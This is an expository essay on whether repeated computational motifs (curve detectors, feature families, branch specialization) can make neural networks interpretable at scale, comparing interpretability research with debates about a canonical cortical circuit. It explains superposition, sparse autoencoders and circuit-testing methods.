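# Whether repeated computational motifs make neural networks interpretable at scale

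## What features, circuits and motifs are, in trained networks and in the cortex

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. A training procedure starts with random weights and adjusts them repeatedly until the network does well on its training examples. Engineers can print every weight in a language model they trained and still be unable to tell from them how it picks the next word. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work this out by examining the internal parts of trained networks.

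Even small language models have too many neurons for a research group to investigate one at a time. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) count between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons in each of five models with two to four billion weights. This is why researchers are interested in repetition. If the same small mechanism recurs within one network or across many, understanding it once makes every copy easier to understand. Some neuroscientists have similarly proposed that the cerebral cortex repeats one "canonical" circuit across its whole surface. Both ideas are only as clear as the definition of what counts as the same mechanism or circuit.

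### A transformer in outline

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to that token coming next.

A lookup table, the embedding, first turns each incoming token into a vector: a list of numbers, hundreds long in small models and up to tens of thousands long in large ones. From then on the model holds one such vector for each position in the text and keeps adding to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. The model has a stack of layers (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96), and each layer adds two things to the stream, the output $a$ of its attention heads and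 the output $m$ of its MLP block:

$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

Attention heads are the only parts of a transformer that carry information from one position to another. Each head separately determines how much to draw from each earlier position and what to copy from there into the current one. One head might draw only on the previous token, and another on the most recent name. Several heads work in parallel in every layer.

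The MLP block processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, and passes each number through a nonlinear function. The classic choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The entries of this list are the block's neurons. A second matrix then maps the result back to the stream's width.

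Because every component adds its output to the same sum, a head in layer 3 can write something that no component uses until layer 20. A head typically works in only 64 or 128 of the stream's dimensions, so the stream can carry many signals at once.

Training begins with a random seed, a number that fixes the starting weights and often the order of the data. The model predicts the next token of some text, and the training procedure measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This step is repeated an enormous number of times. Changing only the seed produces a network with quite different weights that usually performs about as well. Similar performance doesn't show that the two networks have learned the same things internally, which is hard to determine.

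### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the text being in Korean or the current clause being about music. Most researchers assume that a network represents a feature as a direction. The activations at a given point in the network are a list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one axis per number. A direction in that space is a combination of neurons in fixed proportions, and the arrow's length along that direction gives the strength of the feature. In the special case where a neuron represents exactly one feature, the feature's direction lies along that neuron's axis.

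Researchers don't agree on a definition of "feature". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three and tentatively favour defining a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron. The word "reliably" makes recurrence across networks part of the definition, so anyone who adopts it can't then present the recurrence of features as a discovery.

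Neurons in trained networks rarely match a single feature. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and the leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons.

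The smallest interesting case has two neurons and three features, A, B and C. (Let the neurons go negative too, which keeps the arithmetic short.) Two axes cannot give three features an axis each. If the three are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle:

$$A = (1,\ 0) \qquad B = (-0.5,\ 0.87) \qquad C = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

When only A is present, the neurons' activations are (1, 0). A later layer recovers the features by taking the dot product of these activations with each feature's direction, which gives 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. ReLU then sets the two negative values to zero, so the result is exactly right. The same method works for B alone and for C alone. When A and B are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so after ReLU the layer recovers the right two features at half their strength.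 When all three are present, they cancel and the activations are (0, 0), the same as for an empty input.

Suppose a researcher measures only the first neuron. Its activation is −0.5 for B alone or C alone. An activation of 0.5 could mean A at half strength, or A and B both at full strength. The network separates the features well enough for its task, but along directions that don't match individual neurons.

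The arrangement helps only if features are sparse, meaning absent most of the time, because then they are rarely active together. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity they kept four, arranged in two opposed pairs, and at 90% they kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. Larger spaces have far more room than this suggests, because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions $n$, even though only $n$ directions can be exactly perpendicular. As Elhage and colleagues acknowledge, it is unclear how much of this geometry survives in a real language model.

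To get the directions back out, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that they train on the activations of the first. In the notation of He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, the basic form is

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

and training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

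$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, $f(x)$ is a much longer list of feature strengths, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction of $x$ from the features. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction of one feature, and the $b$ terms are learned constants. The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the active features, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. Bricken and colleagues split 512 neurons into 4,096 features in the run they studied most closely. He and colleagues, working on a model with 1.7 billion weights, trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features, aiming for 80 or 160 active at a time.

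The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, and no property of the network determines the right size. A bigger dictionary tends to split one broad feature into several narrow ones. A list of a model's features therefore depends partly on the tool used to find them, which complicates comparing such lists between models.

It isn't settled whether autoencoder features work better than plain neurons. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found autoencoder features no better than raw dimensions at locating the variables a model uses in a task. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) accounted almost completely for a model's choice between singular and plural verbs with about 200 MLP neurons, a set as small as the one they got with autoencoder features. This is good evidence that neurons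 are useful units for analysing behaviour, but it doesn't show that each of the 200 has a single meaning.

### Circuits and how researchers test them

A circuit is a set of parts of a network, and the connections between them, that carries out some behaviour. The researcher chooses what counts as a part, which can be a feature, a neuron, an attention head or a whole MLP block, and this choice changes the scale of the problem a good deal. Li and Subramani count hundreds of thousands of neurons in models that have between 234 and 1,188 parts at the level of heads and blocks.

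Superposition also makes it hard to read circuits directly from the weights. In the triangle above, a later neuron that picks up A at strength 1 also picks up B at −0.5 because the two directions overlap, and in the weights this looks like a connection from B. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, regard such spurious connections as a central obstacle to describing circuits for a whole model. They give this as their main reason for turning to attribution graphs, which trace what influenced what on a single prompt.

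Researchers usually test a circuit by interfering with the network and observing how its output changes. Ablation switches off a part by setting its activation to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on some other input. Because removing almost any part hurts performance slightly, Li and Subramani compare each circuit with a random set of other parts, matched in number and type. They attribute only the extra damage to the circuit.

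Activation patching, a more delicate method, runs the model three times, as Zhang and Nanda (2023) describe in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. The researcher first records the model's activations on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", then runs the model on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". The third run repeats the corrupted prompt but replaces the activation of one part with its value from the first run. If the model answers "Paris" in the third run but not in the second, that part carries something the answer depends on. Researchers can also patch from the corrupted run into the clean one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that this finds what breaks a behaviour, while patching from clean into corrupted finds what restores it.

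How the prompt is corrupted matters a lot. Zhang and Nanda searched GPT-2 XL, an older language model, for the layers that supply facts of this kind. The effect peaked two to five times higher when they corrupted the prompt with random noise than when they swapped in another landmark.

To score a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and ask how much of the behaviour is left. The common formula for this faithfulness score is

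$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ measures the behaviour, $G$ is the full network, $C$ is the network with only the circuit intact, and $\varnothing$ is the network with every part ablated. Suppose the prompt is "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", and let $m$ be the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Say the full model scores 4.0, the fully ablated one 0.5, and the circuit alone 3.3. Then $f = (3.3 - 0.5)/(4.0 - 0.5) = 2.8/3.5 = 0.8$. The circuit recovers 80% of the behaviour, which happens to be the usual target when researchers decide how many parts to include.

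The faithfulness score can exceed 1 if the ablation removes parts that were working against the right answer, and it can also fall below 0. It also depends on the ablation method. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports systematically lower faithfulness for a well-known circuit when ablation uses values from other inputs than when it uses averages. Some papers use a different formula. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures how much the circuit's output probabilities differ from the full model's, so a perfect score is 0. One can't compare scores from different papers without first checking the ablation method and the formula.

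A circuit can score high even if the network has a second route to the same answer. To check for this, Arora and colleagues also run the reverse test, in which they ablate the circuit, keep the rest of the network, and apply the same formula. A complete circuit would give a result of 0. If the rest of the network in the example scored 3.0 by itself, the result would be about 0.71, and the researcher would know that the circuit was missing something.

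The circuit may also contain two separate mechanisms. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) searched for a single circuit on an even mixture of sums and questions about which object is in which box. The circuit they found had a faithfulness score of 0.92 on the sums and 0.70 on the box questions. But the circuit found from sums alone scored −0.17 on the box questions, and the circuit found from box questions alone scored only 0.12 on the sums. Faithfulness is therefore evidence about which parts matter, but weak evidence that those parts form one mechanism. A claim that a mechanism recurs needs stronger evidence that the parts form one mechanism.

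### The cortex in outline

The cerebral cortex is the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain. In humans it is two to four millimetres thick and contains roughly 16 billion neurons. A biological neuron sends brief electrical pulses down a fibre to other neurons. Excitatory cells make their targets more likely to fire, and inhibitory cells make them less likely to. About four in five cortical neurons are excitatory, and many of these send fibres to distant parts of the brain. The inhibitory cells come in several types and mostly connect to nearby neurons. A cortical neuron usually either excites all its targets or inhibits them all, whereas a neuron in an artificial network can have positive weights to some targets and negative weights to others.

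Most of the cortical sheet has six layers, numbered from the surface down. Layer 1 has few cell bodies. Layers 2 and 3 send much of their output to other parts of the cortex, and layer 4 receives much of the input from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Layer 5 projects to structures below the cortex, and layer 6 projects back to the thalamus. Some areas depart from this textbook scheme. The primary motor cortex, for example, has hardly any layer 4. The word "layer" can also mislead readers from machine learning, because cortical layers lie on top of one another within a single patch of tissue and signals loop among them. Depth in a network corresponds more closely to the route from one cortical area to the next.

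Areas lie side by side across the cortical sheet. Each area, such as the primary visual cortex at the back of the head, has its own inputs, outputs and functions, and areas differ in the thickness of their layers and their mix of cells. Columns run from the surface down. In the visual cortex of cats and monkeys, neurons that sit above one another tend to prefer edges of the same orientation, and the preference shifts along the sheet. The visual cortex of mice has no such orientation columns. Authors use "column" loosely, some for a thread of about a hundred cells and others for a cylinder about ten times as wide.

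### Three kinds of repetition

A transformer's structure is repetitive even before training. Its builder writes the code for one layer and stacks copies of it, each with the same number of heads and neurons. Each layer also applies the same weights at every position in the text. In a 96-layer model, this repetition by design saves a researcher from learning 96 sets of equations, but it saves little other work, because training gives every layer its own weights and two layers of identical design may end up doing unrelated jobs.

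A motif is a pattern that training produces repeatedly within one network. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) takes the term from systems biology. Its examples include detectors for curves at different angles, where each detector's incoming weights are roughly a rotated copy of its neighbour's, even though the network's code doesn't specify this.

Universality is the claim that separately trained networks learn the same features and circuits. Evidence of motifs, which recur within a single network, is not evidence of universality, or vice versa. A feature that appeared exactly once in each of a hundred networks would be universal but not a motif. A network might also use the same computation in fifty places even though no other network uses it. Motifs reduce the work of explaining one model, while universality lets the explanation of one model carry over to others.

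Component reuse is easy to confuse with any of these, but it involves only one copy of a component, such as a single attention head that serves ten tasks.

In the cortex, designed and learned repetition are harder to tell apart than in trained networks. Genes and development largely determine its six layers and main cell types, which are the closest thing in the brain to repetition by design. Experience then alters the fine connections. An anatomist who finds the same wiring in two areas of one brain cannot tell from the wiring alone whether growth or learning produced it. Comparisons between animals look more like tests of universality, but animals share ancestors and genes, so their brains are not independent solutions to the same problem. Two training runs with different seeds are more independent, although they still share a design and usually the data.

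## The case for understanding recurring circuits once

The best-known case for relying on recurrence comes from a group that Chris Olah led at OpenAI. They worked mostly on InceptionV1, a 2014 network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. The network has roughly 10,000 neurons, few enough for a small group to examine one at a time, and many turned out to be near-copies of one another.

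Some repetition in InceptionV1 is there by design. It is a convolutional network, so each neuron applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image, and a curve detector that works in the top left corner also works in the bottom right. In a 2021 80,000 Hours interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah estimated that this leaves perhaps 10,000 times fewer distinct neurons to study than in a comparable biological network. The argument about motifs concerns the remaining repetition, which nobody designed.

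### Three claims about neural networks

Olah and colleagues set out their position in *Zoom In*, their essay of March 2020, as three claims:

1. Features are the fundamental units of neural networks, and they correspond to directions.
2. Weights connect features to form circuits.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks.

Olah and colleagues modelled their claims on three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of these, but Schwann's account of how new cells form was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues called their own claims speculative, and thought a strong version was worth stating even if part of it turned out to be wrong.

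The essay introduces motifs under its second claim. The group kept finding the same abstract patterns in different circuits, much as Uri Alon and other systems biologists had found small wiring patterns that recur in gene networks. They expected that motifs might matter more than individual circuits in the long run, but they wanted a stock of well-understood circuits first. The three motifs they name are equivariance, unioning over cases, and superposition. Superposition is an odd motif to include because it makes a network harder to interpret. For example, one neuron in the middle of InceptionV1 detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no neuron dedicated to cars and instead spreads the car feature across neurons that mostly detect dogs.

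Olah and colleagues had much less evidence for universality, and they described it as anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors in four image models of different designs, along with detectors for places where fine texture meets a smooth or blurred area. They explained that earlier findings of correlated neurons didn't settle the matter, because two neurons in different networks can correlate strongly while detecting different things. A detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies, for example, fire on many of the same photographs. A proper test would identify the same features over several layers of several models, and then check that the same weights connect them. Olah and colleagues hadn't done that. In the 80,000 Hours interview a year later, Olah said that different networks were "literally learning the same weights", which is a stronger claim than *Zoom In* supports.

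"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" suggests that if universality held in its strongest form, researchers could fill in a "periodic table of visual features" once and consult it for every new model.

### Curve detectors and rotation

Ten neurons in one early layer of InceptionV1 detect curves, each in a different orientation, so that together they cover the full circle. Rotate a picture of a curve and one detector gradually stops firing while its neighbour starts. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, express this with the standard definition of equivariance:

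$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$$

Here $x$ is a patch of the image, $f(x)$ is the list of the ten detectors' activations, and $g$ is a rotation by a tenth of a turn. It acts on the image by turning it 36° and on the list by moving every entry along one place. If a curve gives (0, 0.3, 1, 0.3, 0, …), the rotated curve should give (0, 0, 0.3, 1, 0.3, …). This holds only approximately in the real network.

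The detectors behave alike because their weights are alike. Each one draws mainly on cruder curve detectors in the layer before, through a 5×5 grid of weights for each connection. An earlier detector with the same orientation excites it, and the positive weights in that grid trace out the shape of the curve itself. An earlier detector with the opposite orientation inhibits it. For the next curve detector round the circle, the grids turn with the orientation. In symbols, with $T$ standing for a rotation,

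$$W_{a \to b} = W_{T(a) \to T(b)}$$

so the weights depend only on the angle between the two detectors, once one allows for the turning of the grid. Suppose there were ten detectors in each layer. That would make 100 connections with 25 weights each, or 2,500 numbers. With perfect symmetry, ten grids would determine the rest, and a researcher would have 250 numbers to explain. Olah put the saving for the actual curve circuits at fiftyfold in the 80,000 Hours interview.

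There is good evidence that the explanation of these circuits is broadly right. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built an artificial version by hand from their account of the algorithm, and its neurons responded to synthetic curves much as InceptionV1's do across a range of sizes and orientations. In a talk from the same period, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah said that a small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers. A short program can do that only if the weights follow a regular pattern. The match is still approximate, and *Zoom In* mentions that the real curve detectors have many smaller input weights that nobody understood.

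Olah, Cammarata and colleagues also tested a prediction. If the families they had seen in InceptionV1 were real, similar ones should form in a new network in which they forced half the neurons to come in sets of 16 rotated copies. They trained this network, and it formed families for curves, object boundaries, sharp bumps and partings in fur. It classified images very poorly because nobody had tuned it, so it is a shaky guide to what good networks learn. The result is still some evidence that the families are real, because the prediction could easily have failed.

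InceptionV1 has families of detectors that differ in rotation, colour or size, as well as mirrored pairs. Olah and colleagues compare finding a family to finding an inlined function in a program. A compiler inlines a function by copying its code into every place that calls it, and a reader who recognises the copies only needs to understand the function once.

### Dog heads facing left and right

A network unions over cases when it detects two versions of something separately and then merges them. InceptionV1 does this with dog heads. It has one pathway for heads facing left and another for heads facing right, and the two run through three layers and inhibit each other at every step. Later neurons take input from both pathways and fire for a head facing either way.

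A toy version shows why the order matters. Let $l$ and $r$ be the early evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head:

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}(l - r), \qquad R = \mathrm{ReLU}(r - l), \qquad \text{head} = L + R$$

A clear left-facing dog might have $l = 1$ and $r = 0.2$, which gives a head score of 0.8, and its mirror image gives the same. A meaningless jumble of eyes, fur and snouts might have $l = r = 1$, which gives a score of 0. A network that added $l$ and $r$ would give the real dog 1.2 and the jumble 2. Olah and colleagues had expected something closer to this sum, and were surprised that training had found the better arrangement. Unlike this toy version, the real circuit also has connections that reach the later detectors without going through either pathway. But the pathways do matter. Olah reported in the talk that when the group removed a detector for right-facing heads with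 necks, the network misclassified animals facing right.

The number of motifs in a network is a poor guide to how much work they save, because some save much more than others. The mirrored pathways are a case of equivariance, so someone who has understood the left one already understands most of the right one, which can at best halve the work. The merging step saves very little, as Olah said in the 80,000 Hours interview when he contrasted unions with equivariance. Someone who knows that a neuron belongs to the curve family can predict most of its important weights, but someone who knows only that a neuron merges two cases still has to find out which two.

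### Feature families and larger structures

By 2023 the models of most interest were language models with millions of neurons and probably many more features. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, an informal note he describes as extremely speculative, asks how anyone could understand so many features, and names feature families as one of the biggest hopes. He compares a network to a large database, which people can understand without reading every entry because the entries follow a scheme. Curve detectors form one family that varies by angle, and other families could vary by something more abstract, such as which famous person or which emotion a feature represents.

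The note's evidence from language models is thin. Its main example is a set of neurons that each respond to a particular token in a particular language. These can be treated as a family with two variables, token and language. A thousand tokens in twenty languages would make 20,000 features, and two short lists would describe them all. But a few neurons of this kind don't show that most features in a language model belong to families.

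Olah also hoped for structure on a larger scale than circuits, something like the organs of a body. The clearest example is branch specialization. Most layers of InceptionV1 consist of four parallel branches, which can't exchange information until the end of the layer. Although the training procedure doesn't assign features to branches, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, found all 30 curve-related features of one layer in a single branch with 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. They put the probability of this happening by chance at less than 1 in 10²⁰. They guess that the cause is a feedback loop during training, in which the early part of a branch learns features that the later part can use, and the later part comes to rely on them.

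That branch also looks at larger patches of the image than its neighbours do, which might suit it to detecting curves. Voss and colleagues answer that the matching branch in the previous layer specialises in colour and has no curve detectors, although the two layers contain similar features. The pattern's recurrence is more persuasive. The first layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has two branches, one of which learns to detect black-and-white stripes and the other colour. The same split appears when researchers retrain the network, use a different design, or train on photographs of places.

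The split seems to exist even between layers without branches. Voss and colleagues took the weights between the first two layers of InceptionV1, which are unbranched, and calculated the main ways neurons differ in their connections. The largest difference separated colour from black-and-white, and the next seemed to separate coarse patterns from fine ones. When they trained a small network with four branches in its first layer, the branches divided along both lines. These networks specialise without separate developmental instructions for each part. Two neuroscientists, Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes, remark in a comment published with the article that many in their field would expect areas of the cortex to need such instructions to specialise.

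Superposition hides both kinds of structure. A network loses least when the features that share a neuron rarely occur together, so a car feature ends up on dog neurons. Some of these neurons' connections serve cars and others serve dogs, so sorting neurons by their connections doesn't separate them into clear groups. A feature in a family doesn't show up at all if it has no neuron of its own. Voss and colleagues could see clear specialization only in the earlier layers of InceptionV1, and Olah, in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, says that transformers have far more superposition than vision models.

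Olah predicted in *Interpretability Dreams* that the structure would reappear once researchers could undo superposition, and sparse autoencoders have since made some tests possible. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) found features for curves in orientations that no single neuron covered. She also took apart a neuron that fires for curves in two very different orientations. It split mainly into two ordinary curve features and a leftover feature for both orientations, which shrank as she strengthened the penalty on active features. Gorton says these are chosen examples, but they fit Olah's prediction.

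The evidence from the later layers is less convincing. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, reports that animal features there gather in one branch, citing one with about 40% of its "total norm" in that branch. The branch has an eighth of the layer's neurons, so a random direction would score about $\sqrt{1/8}$, or 35%, if the figure is a ratio of lengths, and about 12.5% if it is a ratio of squared lengths. Bozoukov doesn't specify the measure or compare the figure with chance.

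### What the argument needs

None of these authors sets the argument out step by step, but it needs four premises:

1. A few motifs account for most of a network's computation.
2. Researchers can recognise instances of a motif cheaply.
3. A motif does the same job wherever it occurs.
4. The same motifs persist in new models.

How much work motifs save depends on how much of the computation they cover. If they covered 80% of a network and that part took no effort to understand, the remaining fifth would still limit the saving to a factor of five. Coverage looks high in the early layers of InceptionV1, where Olah and colleagues judged the vast majority of features to vary by rotation, colour, size or some combination. In later layers, rotated copies become less prominent and mirrored pairs more so, and a pair saves far less work than a set of ten rotated copies. Olah said in his talk that the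 group understood about 80% of early vision but only about 3,000 of the network's 10,000 neurons. The early layers are also the simplest, so families may not account for all of that difference.

Language models may have a long tail of rare features. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a dictionary of 13 million features from one of the company's models, including features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods. The model could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street corners, which suggested that at least a hundred times as many features remained to be found. Perhaps these belong to families too, but knowing how a family is organised doesn't reveal what a particular feature represents, and some of what people want to know about a model will depend on particular features.

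If instances of a motif are hard to recognise, understanding it once saves work on explaining circuits but adds work on searching for them. Researchers found the families in InceptionV1 by examining neurons by hand. Biologists can count wiring patterns by computer because most pairs of genes in a regulatory network have no direct connection. In a neural network, nearly every neuron connects at least weakly to every neuron in the next layer, so almost any small pattern appears everywhere and the count depends on which weights researchers ignore. Olah listed this as an open question.

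Recognising a motif may mislead researchers if it can do different jobs in different places. Vernon Mountcastle's argument about a repeated circuit in the cortex also assumes that the circuit does the same job wherever it appears. Even in the curve family, one neuron may have slightly different wiring or a small exception, and Olah and colleagues warn that treating it as a perfect copy could leave gaps in their understanding. Small gaps are harmless for many purposes, but Olah hopes eventually to support claims such as "a model will never lie", which a single unexamined exception could make false. Researchers would have to test every copy to support such a claim. Testing a curve detector on rotated curves is quick, but the equivalent test for a feature deep in a language model is harder to define.

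The premise about new models is universality applied to motifs. *Interpretability Dreams* describes each universal feature as a foothold in future models, and its main example from language models is the induction head, an attention head that helps a model continue a sequence it has seen before. If this premise is false, the other three can still hold, but researchers would have to investigate the next network from scratch unless they could find a way to study only how it differs from the last one. Olah suggested looking for such a method.

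In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues considered the possibility that features and circuits don't recur across models, and didn't think it would be completely fatal. They compared it to a world where every species had cells with entirely different organelles and proteins. Biologists there might give up on understanding cells in general and study a few important species. Interpretability researchers would likewise have to choose a handful of models that matter to society, and hope that these stopped changing every year. Olah and colleagues also allowed for an intermediate case, where some lessons transfer and others don't. A catalogue of features and motifs would still be useful, but researchers would have to check each entry against a new model before relying on it, and would save effort only where checking took less work than starting again.

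## The case against relying on recurring circuits

Some critics of this approach accept that brains and networks reuse parts, but expect many different kinds of part. Others think that a trained network has no short description, or that anyone looking for one should start at a higher level than circuits.

### A repertoire instead of one circuit

*The atoms of neural computation* (Marcus, Marblestone and Dean, 2014) asked whether neuroscientists were wrong to look for a single canonical circuit in the cortex. After nearly four decades, they hadn't agreed on its anatomy or on what it computes. The paper proposed that the cortex instead contains a varied set of building blocks, each performing an elementary computation that the brain can use for many purposes.

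A companion document, *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation* (2014), lists ten candidate computations. It gives several rival mechanisms for some of them, but the table below shows only one per computation.

| Computation | A proposed mechanism | Where it might occur |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid perceptual classification | Detectors for simple patterns feed detectors for complex ones | Visual system |
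| Recognising patterns in space and time | Areas pass signals up and down a hierarchy to weigh competing explanations | Sensory areas |
| Efficient coding of inputs | Neurons compete, so only a few are active at once | Sensory and other areas |
| Working memory | Neurons in a loop keep one another firing | Prefrontal cortex |
| Decision making | Groups of neurons inhibit one another until one wins | Prefrontal cortex |
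| Routing of information | Inhibition blocks some inputs and lets others through | Many areas |
| Gain control | Surrounding activity scales down a neuron's response | Many areas |
| Sequencing of events | Groups of neurons fire one after another in a chain | Language and motor areas |
| Representing and transforming variables | Many neurons jointly encode one quantity | Motor and higher areas |
| Variable binding | Activity in one area acts as a pointer to another | Prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia |

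Variable binding means tying a placeholder, such as the subject of a sentence, to a particular value, such as "dog". In the pointer mechanism, activity in one area selects which other area the brain reads or updates, whatever that area contains. In a rival mechanism, "subject" and "dog" are each a pattern of activity over many neurons, and fixed connections combine the two patterns. The same connections would combine "subject" with "cat". The original table lists 17 possible mechanisms for its ten computations, including such rivals, and Marcus and colleagues call the table a preliminary guess.

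They compare the taxonomy they want to the basic instructions of a microprocessor, which a program reuses in different combinations. So they accept reuse, and a short repertoire could still save a lot of work. In *A lightly-edited email conversation between Adam Marblestone and Holden Karnofsky* (2016), Marblestone said that even 20 or 30 fundamental processes would count as a small number, because neuroscientists could hope to understand all of them.

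If an artificial network used only a small set of motifs, they would take little effort to explain, and most of the work of interpreting the network would be recognising which motif each circuit matched.

Marcus and colleagues suggest that cells may have much the same shapes and positions across the cortex, while molecular tags make cells in different areas form different local connections. An anatomist without a detailed map of those connections would mistake several different circuits for one repeated circuit.

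This part of their argument doesn't carry over to transformers, because nothing like a genome gives layer 40 different instructions from layer 4. In his emails, Marblestone separates three things that the whole cortex might share: a computation, a learning rule, and an interface through which areas communicate. The parts of a transformer share the last two by design, since one training procedure adjusts every weight and every component reads from and adds to the residual stream. Whether they also share computations is an open question, and Marblestone points out that a single learning rule can produce a huge number of different ones.

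Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, defends cortical uniformity. In *Gary Marcus vs Cortical Uniformity* (2020), he went through the ten computations and argued that one algorithm could account for all of them. He later warned that the post contains mistakes, but he still holds the general view. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, he says that someone who really understood how one area works would be well on the way to understanding any other. He regards the differences between areas as different settings of one learning algorithm. Part of his evidence is that three-layered cortex changes gradually into six-layered cortex, whereas one can't turn a sorting program into a program for solving logic puzzles by small steps and have something useful at every step.

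Byrnes also mentions that transformers can learn to produce text, images, music or robot movements, depending on their training. Marcus and colleagues had argued against uniform architectures partly because deep learning had made little progress on language and reasoning. That was a fair point in 2014, but it no longer holds given what language models can now do.

Byrnes expects to find the same *learning* algorithm throughout the cortex. Interpretability researchers already have a transformer's learning algorithm, in its training code, and want to know what it has produced. Byrnes could be entirely right about the cortex even if trained weights contained no motifs.

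Marblestone himself has moved towards the view that the cortex uses a general learning algorithm. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, he suggested that every cortical area may be a very general prediction engine, though he said no one knows. On this view, much of the variety that evolution built would lie in the goals that train each area. O'Reilly (2026), in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, also holds that the neocortex must approximate a powerful general-purpose learning algorithm.

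### Explaining the training instead of the result

If the learning algorithm is simpler than the trained network, perhaps researchers should explain the algorithm instead. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) come close to this conclusion in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and people who teach the subject understand those lines well. The trained network has millions of weights, and nobody Lillicrap and Kording knew felt they grasped how it tells a cat from a dog.

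Tic-tac-toe and Go differ in how well a few rules can describe good play. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules can't be beaten. Go has no known short set of rules for judging a position. The rules for playing Go well seem to be heavy-tailed, meaning that any short list of them leaves out a lot of information about how to play better. Writers of Go manuals have long tried to shorten the list, largely without success.

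Most of the information in a capable network comes from the world, and much of it is arbitrary. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and one in a famous song is red. These facts don't follow from a general principle, so a network has to store them. A description of the network that left them out might be short enough to understand, but a system built from it would contain less information about balloons. In past work, researchers couldn't readily compress networks for classifying ordinary photographs below about 100,000 parameters, and people couldn't interpret even the compressed versions.

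Lillicrap and Kording also reject a comparison with physics. Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable and have short memories. Each neuron in a brain may be unique, and its memory may go back to the animal's birth. Motifs would make some parts of a network interchangeable, as the curve detectors in InceptionV1 roughly are, but the parts that store facts about balloons are much less likely to be.

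They advise studying architectures, objectives and learning rules, and in the brain, development and plasticity. They do recommend looking at circuit motifs in the brain, because genes probably specify them. The nearest equivalent in a transformer is the architecture, which its builders specified, so their recommendation does not support searching for motifs that arise in training.

One possible reply is that part of a network's description can be short even if the rest is long. Lillicrap and Kording divide an account of the brain into compact principles (learning rules) and incompressible data (experience). An account of a trained network could be divided similarly, into a short explanation of how it retrieves and combines facts and a very long list of the facts. Olah's comparison of a network to a database depends on something like this division, but nobody has shown that a large language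 model can be divided so cleanly.

Another reply comes from grokking. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a model that seems for a long time only to memorise its training examples abruptly starts to get new ones right. Its internal complexity usually falls at the same time, which suggests that it has replaced memorised answers with a general rule. So a trained network can have a more compact description than its weights suggest. But the best-known cases are small networks trained on arithmetic, which is much simpler than the tasks large language models perform.

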